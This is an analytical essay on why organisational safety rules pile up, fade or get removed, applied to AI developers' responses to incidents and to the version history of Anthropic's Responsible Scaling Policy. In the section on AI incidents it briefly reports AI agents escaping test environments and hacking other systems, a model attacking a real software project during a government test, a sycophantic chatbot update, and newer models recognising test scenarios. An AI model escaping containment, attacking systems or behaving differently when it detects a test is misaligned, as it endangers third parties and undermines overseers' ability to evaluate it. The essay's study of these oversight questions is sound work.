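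The reminder mattered even though it gave people no new information. Adams explains in UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving* that participants in both groups knew removal was free when the researchers quizzed them. This suggests that many of those who added blocks had overlooked removal rather than rejected it. In other experiments, people removed more after practice and less when they had to do a second task at the same time. Staff writing a new rule in the week after an accident are more like the people doing a second task than the people who had practiced.

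In *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021) point out problems with these experiments. The instructions regularly told people to "add or subtract" but never to "subtract or add", and some versions mentioned adding but not removing. The colour patterns also started with more white squares than green ones, which may have encouraged people to see the green squares as the object to build up.

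Later results are mixed. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, repeated two of the tasks with 55 Swedish and American adults. They found no preference for adding in the basic symmetry task. In the Lego task, they found a bias toward adding only when they counted solutions that both added and removed pieces as adding. The Swedish adults were more likely than the Americans to remove things. But changing the order of "add" and "take away" in the Lego instructions made no difference, which counts against one of Fischer's objections.

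Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, found the bias again in a much larger sample of 1,339 people, although people added less often when removal was more efficient. The researchers gave the same tasks to two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the models' answers showed a stronger bias than people's did. Both models are now old, and current ones may behave differently, but it would still be worth checking a model for this bias before asking it to draft a company's response to an incident.

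People probably do tend to overlook removal, but how strongly depends on the task and the person. The university suggestions are the closest of these results to actual rule-making, but also the hardest to interpret, because a new president who asks for ideas may be inviting additions. The experiments also leave out the social side of the problem. Someone at a company who thinks of dropping a rule may worry about being blamed for it, and still has to persuade colleagues who expect strong evidence. A reminder to consider removal might help people think of it, but would do little about these social obstacles.

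### How attention fades

The effort behind safety rules often fades, even though the rules themselves may last. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied what drug companies do after a serious error. Serious errors included products that the company withdrew on safety grounds, that the US regulator refused to approve, or whose labels received a new boxed warning. Of the 146 companies in the sample, 48 had at least one such error between 1997 and 2004, according to UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*.

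After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers took as a sign of less attention to innovation. The companies also tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, which the researchers took as a sign of attention to safety. Both changes later faded. The researchers blame staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors, and complacency after a long period without serious errors. In their account, the renewed focus on other goals then helps cause the next error.

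These measures are indirect. A company whose drug fails to win approval may have to run more trials before it can apply again, whether or not its managers have become more careful. The study also counted patents, tests and articles, so it is not evidence that the companies repealed any rules when their attention shifted.

*Drift and Adjustment in Organizational Rule Compliance* (Martinez-Moyano, McCaffrey and Oliva, 2014) offers an explanation of why people stop following rules that are still in force. Its model describes how financial firms balance production against compliance. The benefits of production are immediate and certain, while the risks that rules guard against are distant and uncertain. An earlier working paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Rule Compliance*, simulates this trade-off on a computer. The central quantity in the simulation is the pressure to produce, the gap between a firm's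 capacity and the capacity it would need to finish its work on time while following the rules.

Suppose a firm has 100 deals waiting and wants to finish them in ten days. If each deal takes one person a full day when staff follow every rule, the firm needs ten people. If it has only eight, they can still finish on time by skipping some checks and spending 0.8 of a day on each deal. The shortcut solves the problem at once without changing any rule, and any harm may not appear for years.

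Compliance staff inside a firm bring in no revenue, so they normally have less influence than the people who make deals. Martinez-Moyano and colleagues argue that the influence of compliance staff peaks shortly after a scandal and declines as the crisis recedes. Outside regulators are more consistent because they don't depend on the deals in the same way, but they learn about problems later.

The model draws on 2,680 disciplinary cases at the New York Stock Exchange between 1990 and 2003 and on interviews with twenty people. But the researchers judged it by whether the patterns it produced were plausible given earlier research, so it is a carefully worked-out hypothesis about how compliance declines but much weaker as evidence that compliance does decline.

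Fading attention could be one of the reasons rules accumulate. If compliance staff know that their influence won't last, they have good reason to get as many rules as possible written down while it does. The working paper quotes a speaker at an industry conference in March 2004, after a series of scandals, who told other compliance officers that "in many respects this is our time" and urged them to take advantage of it. The researchers add that talk of new pressures had preceded every expansion of compliance programmes in the previous 34 years.

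The combined effect may be worse than either process alone. Suppose a company spends 100 hours a week on 20 safety rules, or five hours on each. After an accident, it adds ten rules and raises the total to 150 hours, still five per rule. When attention fades, the total returns to 100 hours, but all 30 rules remain, so each gets a little over three hours. After a second accident and another quiet period, there are 40 rules, and each gets two and a half hours, half as much as at the start.

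### What AI developers changed after incidents

Public failures at several AI developers since 2025 allow a rough comparison. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said that its usual tests and a trial with users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had not tested specifically for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to hands-on checks, improve its tests, and add an optional trial phase for some users to give feedback before release.

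Employees at Elon Musk's company xAI were able to change the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. In February 2025 someone told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change and said an employee had made it without permission. In May another unauthorised change led Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that whoever made this change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, add further checks on changes to them, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

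In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters (December 2026) linked these disclosures to investigations planned by the European Commission. The table below also includes OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reported that no harm resulted.

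| Incident | Process change announced | Anything removed | Known to be in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Behaviour problems can block a launch; optional user trial; more hands-on checks; better tests | The faulty update | Partly. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reported sycophancy tests |
| xAI: unauthorised changes to Grok, February and May 2025 | Published instructions; further checks on changes; round-the-clock monitoring | The unauthorised instructions | Partly. xAI published the instructions; the rest is unconfirmed |
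| OpenAI: Hugging Face incident, 2026 | Stronger monitoring and security; a rewrite of the framework, as Constantin reported | None known | Partly. The reported 20% computing overhead suggests that the monitoring is running |
| Anthropic: agents that left test environments, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| UK AI Security Institute: attack during a test, July 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

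Every process change in the table is an addition. OpenAI and xAI removed only what had gone wrong, and the table shows no company retiring an older safety check to make room for a new one. This fits the ratchet, but the test is weak, because rules should also multiply right after an incident if attention later fades. The two accounts differ in what they predict for later years, and the oldest of these incidents happened less than two years ago.

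The Grok case also fits the idea that a rule can exist without controlling what people do. The May incident happened three months after a similar one in February, and the employee responsible bypassed an existing review. Adding more checks might fix this, but only if employees can't bypass those too. It isn't clear from xAI's account whether the company had become less careful after February or had never enforced the review properly.

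Because xAI had published Grok's instructions, outsiders could see that it deleted a line telling the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims after Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025. xAI did remove an instruction after an incident, but the line had loosened Grok's behaviour, so deleting it tightened the restrictions. Counting suspensions would put this deletion in the same category as the removal of an unnecessary check.

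Developers can also respond to an incident by changing the model instead of the rules. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed its test scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less often. Their outputs also described the scenario as a test more often, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising it. If a better model has solved the problem, the developer may not need a new rule, and someone who looked only at its rulebook would miss the fix.

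The table's biggest weakness is that it relies mostly on announcements. After a public failure, a company has every reason to describe the safeguards it is adding and little reason to mention the ones it is dropping. OpenAI might have merged several old checks into its new launch process, but outsiders would see only the addition. The "not established" entries are equally ambiguous, since Anthropic and the institute may have changed internal procedures that don't appear in public documents.

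The selection of cases is also biased. These incidents became public, and managers are under the most pressure to add a visible new rule when that happens. Incidents that staff handled quietly, by fixing a fault or applying an existing rule, are much less likely to appear here.

Finally, most of the promised measures happen inside the company, so the public record could look the same whether OpenAI stopped running its optional user trials or kept running them after they no longer found anything. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need the company to report, a year or two after each incident, which measures it still uses and what they have caught.

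## When rules are revised or dropped, and whether removal programmes work

Researchers have followed thousands of individual rules to see when organisations keep, rewrite or delete them. In some organisations, the longer a rule went unchanged, the less likely staff were to revise it and the more likely they were to delete it. This suggests that outdated rules do eventually go, but may stay in force for a long time first without being updated. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, and researchers have measured very little of what happens when an organisation sets out to remove rules.

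### Two predictions about old rules

A simple formula for duration dependence is:

h(t) = h₀ · exp(ct)

Here t is the number of years since the rule last changed, h(t) is the hazard rate, and h₀ is the rate just after a change. Rules harden with time if c is negative and become more likely to change if c is positive. If h₀ is 0.20 per year, then after ten years without a change the rate falls to about 0.07 with c = −0.1 and rises to about 0.54 with c = +0.1.

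*Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003) gives reasons why a rule might become either less or more likely to change as it ages. Organisations want reliable, legitimate and efficient rules, which favours leaving them alone. People also learn a rule, train others in it and build forms around it, so changing it becomes more disruptive every year. But the organisation grows and the world around it changes, so a rule that nobody updates fits worse over time, and the pressure to change it should build.

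Studies had found that, in some settings, revisions became rarer with time, as the first argument predicts, and suspensions became more likely, as the second predicts. Schulz built a simulation to explain this, based on the idea that organisations tolerate a certain amount of obsolescence.

Suppose a company requires a manager's signature for any purchase over $500. If prices rise by 4% a year, the limit is slightly too low after two years, but nobody revises it, and staff learn to split their orders instead. After twenty years the limit is worth less than half its original value, the company buys everything through a website, and changing the figure would no longer help. The company then drops the rule. Schulz calls rules like this "impermanently institutionalized", because people treat them as fixed until they are beyond repair.

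The simulation shows that tolerance could produce the pattern, but not that it did in any real organisation. The pattern itself isn't entirely settled either. Osadchiy reports that an earlier analysis of the Stanford data by Schulz found some support for a revision rate that rises more and more slowly over time.

### Eighteen years of rules at a German bank

Much of the other evidence comes from the personnel rules of one German bank, which introduced its rulebook at the end of 1970. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002) report in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* that almost any employee could propose a change. The "rule administrator" for that area consulted the managers concerned and decided on it. The bank sent the new pages to its departments every week. By the end of 1988 it had made 655 changes to 246 rules.

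Beck and Kieser (1997), in *Standard operating procedures and organizational learning*, found that rule revisions and suspensions at the bank had different causes. Revisions depended mainly on people's experience with the rule. Staff got used to some rules and left them alone, but other rules kept failing, and staff kept revising them until they worked. Changes in the bank or its surroundings made suspensions more likely but had hardly any effect on revisions.

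The bank was less likely to abolish a rule the longer ago it had first written it, but more likely to do so the longer the current wording had stood. The second effect suggests that wording becomes obsolete, and Beck and Kieser could explain it by changes in the bank and its environment. The bank got rid of old wording only when something drew attention to it, not simply because time had passed.

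*Unspectacular Organizational Change in Normal Times*, a later paper on the same bank, describes revision and suspension as complementary, because the need to suspend a rule grows as revisions become rarer. This is close to Schulz's account. The bank is also the German organisation that Beck and Schulz compared with an American university.

*The Complexity of Rule Systems, Experience, and Organizational Learning* tested whether a large rulebook at one bank made each rule harder to change. The size of the rulebook did not seem to impede revision, contrary to what the researchers expected, and longer rules were more likely to change than shorter ones. This supports treating too many rules and rigid rules as separate problems, at least at a company where many people have the authority to fix a rule.

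### Why a falling rate can mislead

Rules differ in how often they need changing. Osadchiy reports that one of the bank's rules changed fifty times, while 103 of the 246 never changed. Researchers can't measure all the reasons for these differences, and the differences they miss can make rules appear to harden over time when they don't.

In a hypothetical set of 100 new rules, 50 are important and 50 are minor. Each year, staff revise 40% of the important rules they have not yet changed and delete none. They also revise 5% of the unchanged minor rules and delete another 5%. Each rule's chances of being revised or deleted stay the same from year to year.

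| Year | Important rules still untouched | Minor rules still untouched | Share revised that year | Share deleted that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 18 | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 32.8 | 10.8% | 4.2% |

The revision rate falls by half and the deletion rate rises by two thirds, even though no rule has become harder to change or gone out of date. Important rules leave the untouched group faster, so minor rules make up more and more of that group. This reproduces the whole pattern Schulz wanted to explain, without assuming any tolerance for obsolete rules.

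Beck, Brüderl and Woywode tried to solve this problem with *fixed effects*, a method that compares each rule only with itself at other times. They applied it to the bank and to the quality rules of a large manufacturer. With ordinary methods, a bank rule that had changed often in the past was more likely to change again. With fixed effects the result reversed, and each change made another one less likely. The researchers take this as a sign of refinement, in which people learn from each revision, so the rule fits better and needs less work. Six years later, *Momentum or deceleration?* (Beck, Bruederl and Woywode, 2008) reported the same reversal in three data sets.

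The fixed-effects results on time are much less dramatic, and they give little support to the idea that rules become harder to change the longer they go unchanged. At the bank, each additional year since the last change lowered the odds of another change by about 8%, but each additional year of the rule's total age raised them by about 7%. Both measures rise together while a rule goes unchanged, so the two effects almost cancel out. At the manufacturer, time since the last change had no significant effect, while total age raised the odds considerably.

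The method also has a weakness. If a rule changed exactly once, no later month contains a change, so the method counts the rule as evidence that a change prevents further changes. Among the months up to and including that change, the change always falls in the last one, when the rule is oldest, so the rule seems more likely to change as it ages. The bank rules that changed at all did so between four and five times on average, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Some of the apparent refinement may therefore be a product of the method.

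Fixed effects can't help with suspensions, because an organisation normally suspends a rule only once, which leaves nothing to compare. So the claim that rules become more likely to disappear as they age could still be wrong because of the problem in the table.

### Rules that change in editions

The bank could replace one page at a time. Other organisations revise their rules in batches, and their histories look different.

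Osadchiy studied the guidelines of UNESCO's World Heritage programme, which govern how historic and natural sites are listed. Thirteen editions appeared between 1977 and 2004, with 368 versions of 180 rules. After a rule changed, its chance of changing again rose for a while and then fell. This could be because rules go out of date at first but later become so familiar that people stop questioning them. However, the statistical model could fit only a rate that falls throughout or one that rises and then falls, so it could not have detected a rate that keeps rising. It also treated revisions and suspensions as the same kind of change.

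The committee in charge changed rules more slowly when its members came from countries that were more culturally distant from one another, and more quickly after UNESCO's staff grew or the programme listed many new sites. Rule changes also took longer after two advisory bodies issued charters and resolutions. Osadchiy expected the opposite, and suggests that these documents may have substituted for changes to the guidelines. If so, a rule's text can stay the same while other documents change how it is applied in practice.

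UNESCO overhauled the guidelines in 2005. In 1999 they had 38 pages plus 8 pages of annexes. The new edition had 76 pages plus 60 pages of annexes.

In the Canadian province of British Columbia, by contrast, the water law repeatedly shrank, as *Weber and legal rule evolution* found. *Cleaning Up the Water Law of British Columbia*, a follow-up by Schulz, Jennings and Patient, examined why particular sections changed. The researchers collected 645 amendments and 242 repeals between 1914 and 2003, along with 312 court cases that referred to the law. They divided its history into three editions, which began in 1914, 1939 and 1979, and found that changes spiked at the 1939 and 1979 overhauls.

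Sections that dealt with more topics changed more often because they had more problems that needed fixing. The researchers had considered that such sections might instead be too complex to amend. Sections were more likely to be amended after court cases that the government lost or that involved several areas of law, and less likely after narrow disputes. A narrow ruling can settle how a section applies, which leaves less reason to rewrite it.

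Amendments also became rarer when legislators were busy with related laws, and around changes of the governing party. This suggests that legislators have limited attention to divide between repairing existing laws and other work. Amendments became less likely as more time passed since the last one, but Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between sections might explain this.

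Dividing the number of changes by the total time that rules were in force and open to change gives a rough comparison:

| Rules | Period | Changes | Changes per rule per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bank, personnel | 1970–1988 | 655 | 0.33 |
| Manufacturer, quality management | 1992–2000 | 99 | 0.17 |
| UNESCO, World Heritage | 1977–2004 | 186 | 0.06 |
| British Columbia, water law | 1914–2003 | 887 | about 0.06 |

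Only the last two rows include removals, so the real gap is slightly larger than it appears. A bank rule changed about once every three years, and a section of the water law about once every sixteen. The subjects are too different for this to prove anything about procedures, but we would expect this gap if rules change more often when an administrator can fix a single page than when a legislature or an international committee has to act.

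### Links between rules, and who may change them

*Embedded Rule Change*, a 2014 doctoral thesis, examined the clinical guidelines of a Canadian regional health organisation from 1989 to 2010 and recorded which ones cited which. According to UBC's page on the researcher Martin Schulz, guidelines were revised significantly more often once others began to cite them, although a rule that many others depend on might seem harder to change.

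The thesis explains this as *rule strain*. Suppose a guideline on hip surgery starts to cite one on blood thinners. Surgeons now rely on a text that other doctors wrote with other patients in mind, and the problems they run into become reasons to revise the blood thinner guideline. New citations to a guideline, and revisions to the guidelines citing it, also affected how often it changed. Being cited at all mattered, but the number of guidelines citing it had no systematic effect. *The Dynamics of Embedded Rules* (Zhu and Schulz, 2019), a journal article on healthcare, took up the same question.

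Clinical guidelines may be a favourable case, because doctors see patients every day and quickly discover when a guideline doesn't work. A rule about a rare catastrophe could have just as many links without giving anyone that kind of experience. Still, the finding could help explain why Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026 even though several other requirements depend on it. Isolated rules may be the ones to worry about, since nobody outside their own area has a reason to complain about them.

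Volunteers write Wikipedia's policies, and in principle almost anyone can edit them. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, found that after the site became suddenly popular, its editors introduced stricter quality control and software that helped them reject bad contributions. The formal process for writing policies "calcified" against changes, especially changes by newcomers. Norms also tended to become entrenched over time on hundreds of smaller wikis.

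Some of this hardening may have been justified. A site with millions of readers attracts vandals and cranks, and a policy that has survived years of argument is probably better than most newcomers' first suggestions. But newcomers are also the most likely to notice that a rule makes no sense to anyone who wasn't there when it was written. Almost any employee at the bank could propose a change, but an administrator had to approve it. People could edit Wikipedia's policies directly, but experienced editors could then undo the edit. A formal right to suggest changes is therefore weak evidence that suggestions are adopted.

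### Removing rules on purpose

Most of the removals described so far happened because someone noticed a problem. Organisations can also set up a programme to look for rules to remove, as the German bank did in 1989. It wanted a shorter and more manageable rulebook, so it merged some rules, reordered or shortened others, and abolished those it no longer wanted. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode ended their dataset a year earlier, because preparations for the redesign had already caused unusual activity. Their study therefore can't show whether the shorter rulebook worked better, or whether it grew again.

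*Expiry dates*, also called sunset clauses, make a rule lapse on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The people who want to keep the rule have to make the case for it, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

When rules have expiry dates, renewing them can become a formality. The US Congress attached expiry dates to several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then extended them repeatedly before three lapsed in 2020. Reviews also take time. A company with 60 rules that each expire after three years has to review 20 a year. If a proper review takes three days, the company needs 60 working days a year. If the rulebook doubles and the company assigns no more staff, each review gets a day and a half.

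Expiry dates are also risky for rules against rare disasters, because the rules' defenders may have no evidence to offer when the date arrives. Staff would do better to ask whether the activity such a rule covers still takes place and whether the check could still detect the danger, since they can answer both questions without waiting for an accident.

Under a *one-in-one-out* policy, an organisation must remove an old rule, or an equivalent burden, whenever it adds a new one. Britain's government adopted such a policy in 2011, measuring burdens by their estimated cost to business. British Columbia had gone further in 2001, setting out to cut its regulatory requirements by a third in three years, and it exceeded that target. The measured drop in the number of requirements doesn't show whether the remaining ones worked better or whether anyone lost protection.

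People can also game targets like these. A department can merge two short rules into one long one and claim a removal. In the European Union, where new legal acts became fewer but contained more obligations, a target based on the number of acts would have appeared successful. The easiest rules to delete are those that nobody follows, and removing them saves hardly any work. New rules may also follow the removals, as they did at the university Schulz studied. Such targets pose a further danger for safety rules, because a developer that discovers a new threat should be able to add a test for it without first having to delete something.

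Hale and Borys (2013) proposed a method for managing workplace safety rules that treats removal as part of ordinary maintenance. Managers watch how people use existing rules, find out why they depart from them, and then decide whether to enforce, redesign or scrap each one. The people who follow the rules take part in these decisions. The method addresses a weakness of expiry dates, because managers review a rule when it causes trouble instead of on a set date. But Hale and Borys based their framework on a review of earlier research and did not run an experiment, so their work doesn't show how many rules the method would remove or whether it would prevent accidents.

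Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of *decluttering* in construction are also untested. Deletion may be the wrong remedy for three of the four families of clutter that Raheemy and colleagues identified, because these three contain useful activities that companies carry out badly, and a company that deleted them all would lose some protection.

A trial would be fairly easy to design. A builder with forty sites could drop one form at twenty of them, chosen at random, and compare the two groups over six months on time saved and hazards found and fixed. Serious injuries are too rare to compare at this scale, but the trial would still be a better basis for deciding whether to keep the form than fear of removing it or a conviction that it is useless.

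### What this predicts for a safety framework

A frontier safety framework resembles UNESCO's guidelines more than the German bank's rulebook, because a small group has to approve each change and changes arrive in a new edition. We should therefore expect most paragraphs to stay the same through several editions and a few to change in nearly all of them. The developer will probably rewrite the whole document occasionally, because so many paragraphs no longer fit. Staff can probably change the underlying test protocols and checklists more easily, so they should make small fixes to these more regularly, although outsiders can't see whether this happens.

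The cycle is also likely to run faster at AI developers than it did in British Columbia, where the first two versions of the water law lasted about 25 and 40 years. A rule written for a chatbot in 2023 could be obsolete by 2026. If developers tolerate small mismatches in the way Schulz describes, their rules will be beyond repair within a few years.

Frequent new versions after a rewrite are weak evidence of steady maintenance. Koch (2002) found that fundamental changes in organisations, such as mergers, lead to a series of smaller adjustments as people fit the old rules to the new arrangement. One would therefore expect a burst of minor revisions after Anthropic rewrote its RSP in 2026, whether or not it maintains the policy steadily. It would be more informative to see whether the company is still repairing individual paragraphs two or three years later, including those no incident has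 drawn attention to.

Rewriting a framework does not always shorten it. The overhauls of the water law left less text, while UNESCO's left about twice as much, so the length of a new edition depends on its writers' aims. A developer that wants to remove obsolete requirements will probably have to make that an explicit aim of the rewrite and keep a list of what it removed and why.

New laws may slow small fixes to a developer's safety framework. Legislators in British Columbia amended the province's water law less when they were working on related legislation, and a developer's policy staff face a similar problem when several governments introduce requirements at once. The few people who understand the framework well enough to fix it are likely to be the ones writing the documents that regulators want.

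## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version by version

Anthropic's RSP is the best place to check these expectations, because the company publishes old versions and logs what it changed. According to the log, which covers nine versions, Anthropic often revises its rules and regularly adds new ones, but rarely deletes one without replacing it. Even so, the policy has not grown longer, because Anthropic has replaced detailed requirements with general ones and put much of the detail in other documents.

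### Coding the changelog

The table below sorts the changes in Anthropic's changelog for the RSP into rule births, revisions and suspensions. A birth adds a duty, threshold or power that the previous version lacked. A suspension ends one without replacing it. Any other change is a revision. If one entry combines several changes, each addition and removal counts separately, and the alterations together count as one revision. Splitting a threshold in two counts as a revision and a birth, and merging two counts as a revision and a suspension. Corrections to style, terminology and typos don't count.

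| Version | In force from | Days since previous | Births | Revisions | Suspensions | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | – | – | – | – | Starting text |
| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | 7 | 9 | 1 | General standards in place of detail; first AI research threshold; new reports |
| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | 167 | 2 | 2 | 0 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Narrower protection against insiders |
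| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | 286 | at least 4 | not countable | at least 2 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Clearer AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 | New role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust in outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Reworded threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | 43 | 1 | 4 | 0 | AI research threshold again; new rules for risk reports |
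| Total without 3.0 | | | 13 | 21 | 1 | |

The changelog describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation, so the figures in that row are minimums based on the documents themselves. The four births are the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the risk reports, outside review of those reports, and a set of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The two suspensions are the second AI research threshold and the duty to meet Anthropic's safeguard standards whatever other developers do. Many readers had taken that duty as a promise to pause.

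The suspension count depends heavily on the coding rule. Thirteen births and one suspension looks like accumulation, but there would be eight suspensions if we also counted every specific requirement that was replaced by a more general or narrower one. Version 2.0 would add five: the automatic trigger for models able to replicate themselves, the tests specified in advance, two numerical standards for testing, and the list of required safeguards. Version 2.1 would add a promise to define the next safety level's tests ahead of time, and version 2.2 would add protection against certain insiders.

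The coding also follows Anthropic's own descriptions, which are not always consistent. Version 2.0 dropped the requirement to protect models at the lower of two security levels against distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy on a model's answers. Anthropic called this removing a commitment, so it counts as a suspension. Version 2.2 removed certain insiders from the attackers covered by the higher level. Anthropic presented that as a change of scope, so it counts as a revision, although both changes removed a kind of attacker from a security standard.

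The changelog omits some changes. The first version required Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer to report to the board and the trust every quarter on how the company was carrying out the policy, and to point out any deficiencies. It also required the company to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Neither duty is in version 3.4, and the changelog doesn't record their removal. The thresholds still cover chemical and biological weapons but no longer cover radiological and nuclear ones, and the changelog omits that change too.

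Even Anthropic's two records of the same update can differ. The changelog lists three changes in version 3.1, including one to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on risk reports. The notes on Anthropic's website list two, omitting the one about feedback, and mention smaller edits "for style and clarity". The omission is probably careless, since anyone could find the change in the marked-up copy. But a researcher who relied on only one record would miss some changes.

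### Bursts and quiet periods

The first four gaps between versions averaged 222 days, and the last four averaged 34. Anthropic then slowed down again. On 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4 as the latest, 147 days after that version took effect, which is longer than the previous four gaps combined.

Anthropic followed the February 2026 rewrite with four updates in 134 days, containing thirteen changes under the coding rule above. Version 2.0, also a major overhaul, had two small updates in the next seven months, then none until the next rewrite. These updates fit Koch's finding that a fundamental change in an organisation leads to a series of smaller adjustments. Two cycles are too few to establish a pattern, but if the second resembles the first, the next big change to the RSP will come after a long quiet period and again affect most of the document.

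Anthropic has revised its policy much more often than the organisations that researchers have studied revised their rules. Its first two editions lasted 13 and 16 months, while editions of British Columbia's water law lasted decades and UNESCO issued a new edition of its World Heritage guidelines roughly every two years.

Changes are concentrated in a few places, as one would expect of a policy issued in versions. Version 3.4 has four capability thresholds. Since the rewrite, Anthropic has revised the threshold for automated research twice and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons once. The log lists no revisions to the other two. Over the 281 days to 2 December, the rate was about one change per threshold per year, compared with one every three years for the German bank's rules. With only four thresholds, one more revision would raise this rate considerably.

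The gaps between versions also partly reflect how Anthropic chooses to publish changes. A company that releases each small fix immediately will have shorter gaps than one that saves them up, even if both change their rules equally often. Version 3.4 contained five changes, which Anthropic could have issued as five versions. In the original policy, Anthropic predicted that most updates would be incremental. Six of the eight were, but the other two accounted for most of the change in the policy.

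### What version 2.0 took out

The first RSP was unusually specific. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to have stronger safeguards ready before it trained such a model.

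Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and whenever its *effective compute* had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvements in technique. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model's effective compute came within a factor of six of the dangerous level. Suppose a model just passes at 10 units. The dangerous level should then be at least 60 units, and the next test is due by 40, so the model should still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level when it is tested again.

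This arithmetic worked only if Anthropic could tell how far a model was from danger, and after a year it concluded that the science of testing was too immature for that. In version 2.0 it replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further progress might affect a model's abilities. It kept the fourfold interval, which had made sense mainly because it was smaller than the buffer. Version 3.4 has no interval based on computing power. It sets deadlines for publishing risk reports and requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

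Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described version 2.0 as "more flexible and nuanced". The new version lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. The first version had called for testing what a model could do after extra training and other improvements costing up to 1% as much as its original training. Version 2.0 instead called for testers to match the effort expected from real adversaries. This standard describes the danger better, since an attacker has no reason to stop at 1%, but outsiders can't check it as easily as a number.

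Anthropic also stopped committing to specific tests in advance. Staff now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using whatever evidence seemed best. The company said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. How much this weakened the policy is debatable. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter pointed out that the old policy had never specified any test in full detail. But it did set a pass mark for some of them. For example, a model that succeeded at half of a list of tasks would count as showing early signs of self-replication.

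The required safeguards became more general too. The first version required experts to spend many dozens of hours on each subject trying to extract dangerous help from an ASL-3 model, and required Anthropic to keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Version 2.0 set overall standards and let the company decide how to meet them.

On the same day, Anthropic published a description of its planned ASL-3 safeguards on its website. The description covered seventeen kinds of security control, from software inventories to fake model weights that would attract and expose thieves. The company called it non-binding. The public got more information about Anthropic's security plans than the first RSP had given, but Anthropic could now change a control without asking its board or publishing a new version of the policy.

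This is a sensible way to keep rules from becoming rigid, since security staff shouldn't need a board vote to replace an outdated tool. But outsiders can no longer tell from the RSP whether a particular safeguard is compulsory, and the flexibility that lets staff easily improve a control also lets them drop it.

### Four shortfalls and how Anthropic fixed them

Anthropic published its review of the first year along with version 2.0. It found four places where the company had not met the full letter of its policy:

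| Shortfall | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months |
| Staff replaced the placeholder tasks in the test for autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required | Removed the ambiguity |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
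| Staff had not designed the tests in one subject to establish the sixfold buffer | Replaced the buffer with informal estimates |

The missing techniques were basic even in 2024. They included asking a model the same question several times and keeping the best answer, and having it write out its reasoning before answering. A test without them can make a dangerous model look harmless, so omitting them affected the policy's purpose more directly than testing late did. Anthropic judged that there was little risk it had substantially underestimated its models.

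Anthropic resolved three of the four shortfalls by changing the rule. For the fourth, the missing techniques, it mainly changed what staff did. The company had a reasonable explanation in each case. The three-day delay let staff improve the tests, and the replacement tasks were, in its view, a better measure of the same ability. If the improvement claim is right, this is how revision should work.

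But a company that changes a rule whenever it breaks one will always have a good compliance record. To tell whether a change was an improvement, we would want to know whether the new tests were more thorough than the old ones. We could more easily judge Anthropic's conclusion that it needed more flexible rules if the company had published a second review showing what six-month testing found that three-month testing would have missed.

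These shortfalls were visible because the original rules were specific. A three-month deadline can be missed by three days, but it is hard to say when an informal estimate has fallen short. We should therefore expect Anthropic to disclose fewer such shortfalls under later versions, even if its staff are no more careful.

### A narrower promise in a footnote

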